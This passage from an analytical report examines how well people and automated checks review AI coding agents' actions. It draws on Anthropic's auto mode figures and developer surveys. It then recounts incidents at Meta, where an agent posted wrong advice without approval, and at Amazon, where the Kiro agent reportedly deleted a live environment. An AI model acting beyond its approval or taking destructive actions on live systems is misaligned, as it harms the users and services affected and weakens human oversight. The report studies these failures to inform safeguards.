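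The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the published rates would mean about six seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and seven in auto mode, so serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group or the share that its systems flagged.

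Harm in a session with manual approval may also have occurred without anyone reading a prompt first. Half of users had rules approving some commands in advance, and those commands can run in manual mode without a prompt. The comparison may describe how people use manual mode, but it can't show how well they review the prompts they see.

### Would security operators do better?

Anthropic describes the people in the tester study as professional testers, and as paid developers in its chart caption; they were not security operators. The code was not theirs, and a mistake could not damage anything they were responsible for. An engineer changing their own company's servers has more reason to read the command and knows more about what it might break. However, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

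In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, including infrastructure changes and destructive commands. Of these users, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The proportion for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

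Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems were less careful than other developers about six of the seven types of action.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which makes it less likely that it arose only because heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more freely.

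Developers who said they looked at diffs, which show the lines that have changed, were less likely to report approving infrastructure changes and destructive commands without close review. The survey asked volunteers how closely they review, so it can't show how many dangerous commands they approve. The researchers also discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly.

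Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and promotes auto mode as a way to get more work done. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. It hasn't published the dangerous commands from the study. If they resembled the examples its engineers used to design the check, the 89% may overstate how well the check handles less obvious dangers. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automated review is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

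These reservations affect the check's score more than the testers'. Even if security operators spotted dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve nearly 60% of them.

Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on all of Anthropic's plans, but the company still advises people to review "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure" themselves. A customer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* does this by switching out of auto mode and checking each action by hand when a session involves live cloud systems. Someone who reviews a few important changes to a system they know well may be much more careful than a tester on their fiftieth prompt. The study did not test that situation, so it doesn't show the size of any difference.

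### How many organizations still require approval

Surveys give different impressions of how often a person still has to approve an agent's actions. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a production environment without anyone checking its work.

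*Bounded Autonomy*, a report from the software-review company G2, found that 77% of respondents restricted AI to an assisting role in sensitive work, with mandatory human approval. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because an organization that let agents close routine support tickets alone but required approval for every change to its servers would count towards both the 70% and the 77%.

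Both surveys describe policy, and a policy of mandatory approval is little evidence of how carefully people read the requests. Every tester in Anthropic's study had to approve commands, and most testers approved the dangerous one. To find out how its own staff perform, an organization would need a record of what its agents proposed and how people responded. In the survey that Zorz describes, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems accessed their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took.

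## Two incidents at Meta and Amazon

Unlike the testers in Anthropic's study, engineers working on live systems can cause damage by approving a dangerous command. Two such cases became public through leaks in early 2026. At Meta, an employee followed wrong advice from an AI agent and exposed sensitive data to colleagues. At Amazon, engineers reportedly let an agent make changes itself, and it deleted the environment it was working on. Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage that followed.

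### Wrong advice on a forum at Meta

The Information first reported the Meta incident in March 2026, using internal messages and an incident report. The Verge then obtained a fuller reply from Meta, in an article reproduced as the AI Incident Database's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). The two accounts give this sequence:

1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
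2. A software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyze the question.
3. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, although only the engineer was supposed to see it.
4. An employee acted on the answer, which was wrong.
5. For almost two hours, Meta employees could see company and user data that they had no authorization to view.

Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale. Spokesperson Tracy Clayton confirmed that an engineer had acted on inaccurate advice from the agent, but said that nobody had mishandled user data. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. The claim that the agent posted without approval comes from the internal documents.

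The Verge's article doesn't give the question, the agent's answer or the change the employee made. Without these details, an outsider can't judge whether a careful engineer would have noticed the mistake.

Clayton argued that the agent had only answered a question, that a person could have given the same bad advice, and that the engineer who followed it could have prevented the incident by knowing better or making other checks. The Verge replied that a person might have tested the answer before sharing it. Colleagues on a forum also usually know who the experts are, and a person who is unsure can say so or leave the question to someone else. Meta's argument shows that human advice can cause this kind of incident, but not that it does so as often as the agent's.

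Clayton also pointed out that a footer labeled the answer as coming from a bot, and the employee's own reply in the thread showed they knew this. The label evidently didn't prevent the mistake. It identified the author, but an employee who has had many good answers from the same agent can't tell from a standard footer whether this one is right.

The agent posted without permission, and much of the coverage called it "rogue", but the post exposed no data until an employee acted on it. *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes the incident as an operational failure and calls talk of an AI "rebellion" sensationalism. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, says in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output.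 Restricting the agent's permissions would not have helped, since the employee made the change.

### An agent that deleted a live environment at Amazon

Amazon's engineers use Kiro, an AI coding agent the company launched in July 2025. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had played a part in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report, which cites four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was down for 13 hours.

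Deleting and rebuilding a test environment can be a sensible way to repair it. Doing the same to a live system interrupts the service until the new copy works.

The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

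Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. No customers contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted.

Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or tool can use) and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". An AWS spokesperson said in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* that Kiro by default asks for authorization before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take.

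Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### User error or AI error?

The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If Kiro did, the deletion required both a role that permitted it, which Amazon's explanation covers, and a decision to carry it out, which the newspaper's covers.

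An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, as Amazon says, but might never have chosen to. Whether the agent made the outage more likely depends on how often agents and people attempt such deletions when they have permission. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the published statements include no figures for agents or people.

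Kiro requests authorization by default, but Amazon hasn't said whether the engineer received a permission prompt for the deletion. The engineer may have approved it, or may have configured Kiro to act without approval. The senior employee's remark suggests the latter, but it is a general description from an anonymous source. Only the first case would count as accepting a wrong recommendation, because in the second the engineer had no specific recommendation to reject.

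The default also has exceptions. Kiro's *Privacy and security*, a documentation page updated in August 2026, says that file changes take effect immediately in the default mode, Autopilot. Shell commands need approval unless they match a list the user has trusted in advance. Kiro checks only the start of each command against the list, so a user who trusts everything beginning with "npm", a common tool for installing packages, could also approve a longer command that goes on to delete files.

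Kiro's *Security considerations*, which covers the command-line version, advises users never to turn off confirmation prompts in live environments. It warns that a request to "clean up old files" might delete important configuration files, and a request to "fix security issues" might change permissions and expose sensitive data. It also makes the user responsible for everything Kiro does. Both pages are newer than the outage, so Kiro may have worked differently in December.

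Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and trained its staff. A second reviewer is a normal precaution against human mistakes, so The Decoder seems to go too far in arguing that these steps cast doubt on the claim of simple user error. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access to live systems without peer review, "AI or not".

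### Where someone could have checked

At Meta a person carried out the advice, while at Amazon a person had delegated the whole action. The opportunities for review were therefore different:

| | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the harmful change | An employee | The agent, according to the Financial Times |
| Check on the agent's output | The engineer could have read the answer before it appeared on the forum | The engineer could have read the proposed deletion, if Kiro asked for approval |
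| Check before the change took effect | The employee could have tested the advice or asked an expert | A second engineer could have reviewed the change |
| Safeguard that needs no reviewer | An automatic block on opening sensitive data to more people | A role without permission to delete the live environment |

The employee at Meta had the best opportunity to catch the error, since nothing would happen until they acted. But people ask technical questions because they don't know the answer, so they are poor judges of a wrong answer that sounds plausible. The engineer who ran the agent may have known more, but the agent posted its answer before the engineer could intervene. The Verge could not establish whether the engineer had planned to post the answer anyway, so having the agent reply privately might not have prevented the incident.

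At Amazon, the useful time for a check was before the agent started. Kiro's *Autopilot* page describes how users can interrupt the agent or undo its changes, but the undo function restores files on the user's own computer and would not bring back a deleted cloud service.

A second reviewer might have noticed the problem at Amazon, but could also have missed it, since many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Developers often skip checks even when they distrust the tool. Sonar, which sells code-scanning software, surveyed 1,100 developers and found that 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project, according to TechTarget.

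A narrower role would have blocked the deletion whether or not anyone read a prompt. The equivalent safeguard at Meta is harder to specify without knowing what the employee changed, because some changes that widen access to data are legitimate.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

A later dispute at Amazon shows how easily a count of incidents can be mistaken for an error rate. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in a single week in early March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say which incident this was.

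One in four would be the share of serious incidents that involved AI, which does not measure how often AI advice is wrong or how often engineers follow AI advice when it is wrong. The count is also disputed. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times reported that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon maintains that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

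An incident shows that someone followed one wrong recommendation, but not how many other wrong recommendations people rejected or followed without harm. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions about permissions in a year and gets 20 wrong, and an employee exposes data by following one of the wrong answers. The public hears of one incident whether employees rejected the other 19 or followed them without visible harm. Employees accepted 5% of the wrong advice in the first case and 100% in the second.

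The same gap affects the claim that people make these mistakes too. Suppose that in one year colleagues answered 100,000 questions and their advice caused ten incidents, while an agent answered 1,000 and its advice caused one. The agent's advice would have caused fewer incidents in total but ten times as many per question.

Public cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because they tend to be the ones that did serious harm and that somebody leaked. A company's name and the involvement of an AI agent make them more newsworthy. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) lists the Meta case on the basis of one news article and treats the details as allegations. If an employee had tested the agent's answer and found the error, the case would probably not have appeared in any database. Controlled trials don't fill this gap for permissions either, since Microsoft's trial of advice on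 access policies did not record how often administrators followed wrong suggestions.

A company could count far more cases than the public sees. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team running Kiro's own servers. The agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts, links each claim to the query behind it, and leaves the decision to an engineer. Somarouthu reports "hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs". This is closer to an error rate than any incident report, because it includes runs that caused no trouble. But the team stores each correction only once, so the total may not include repeated mistakes. It also omits wrong diagnoses that engineers accept without noticing.
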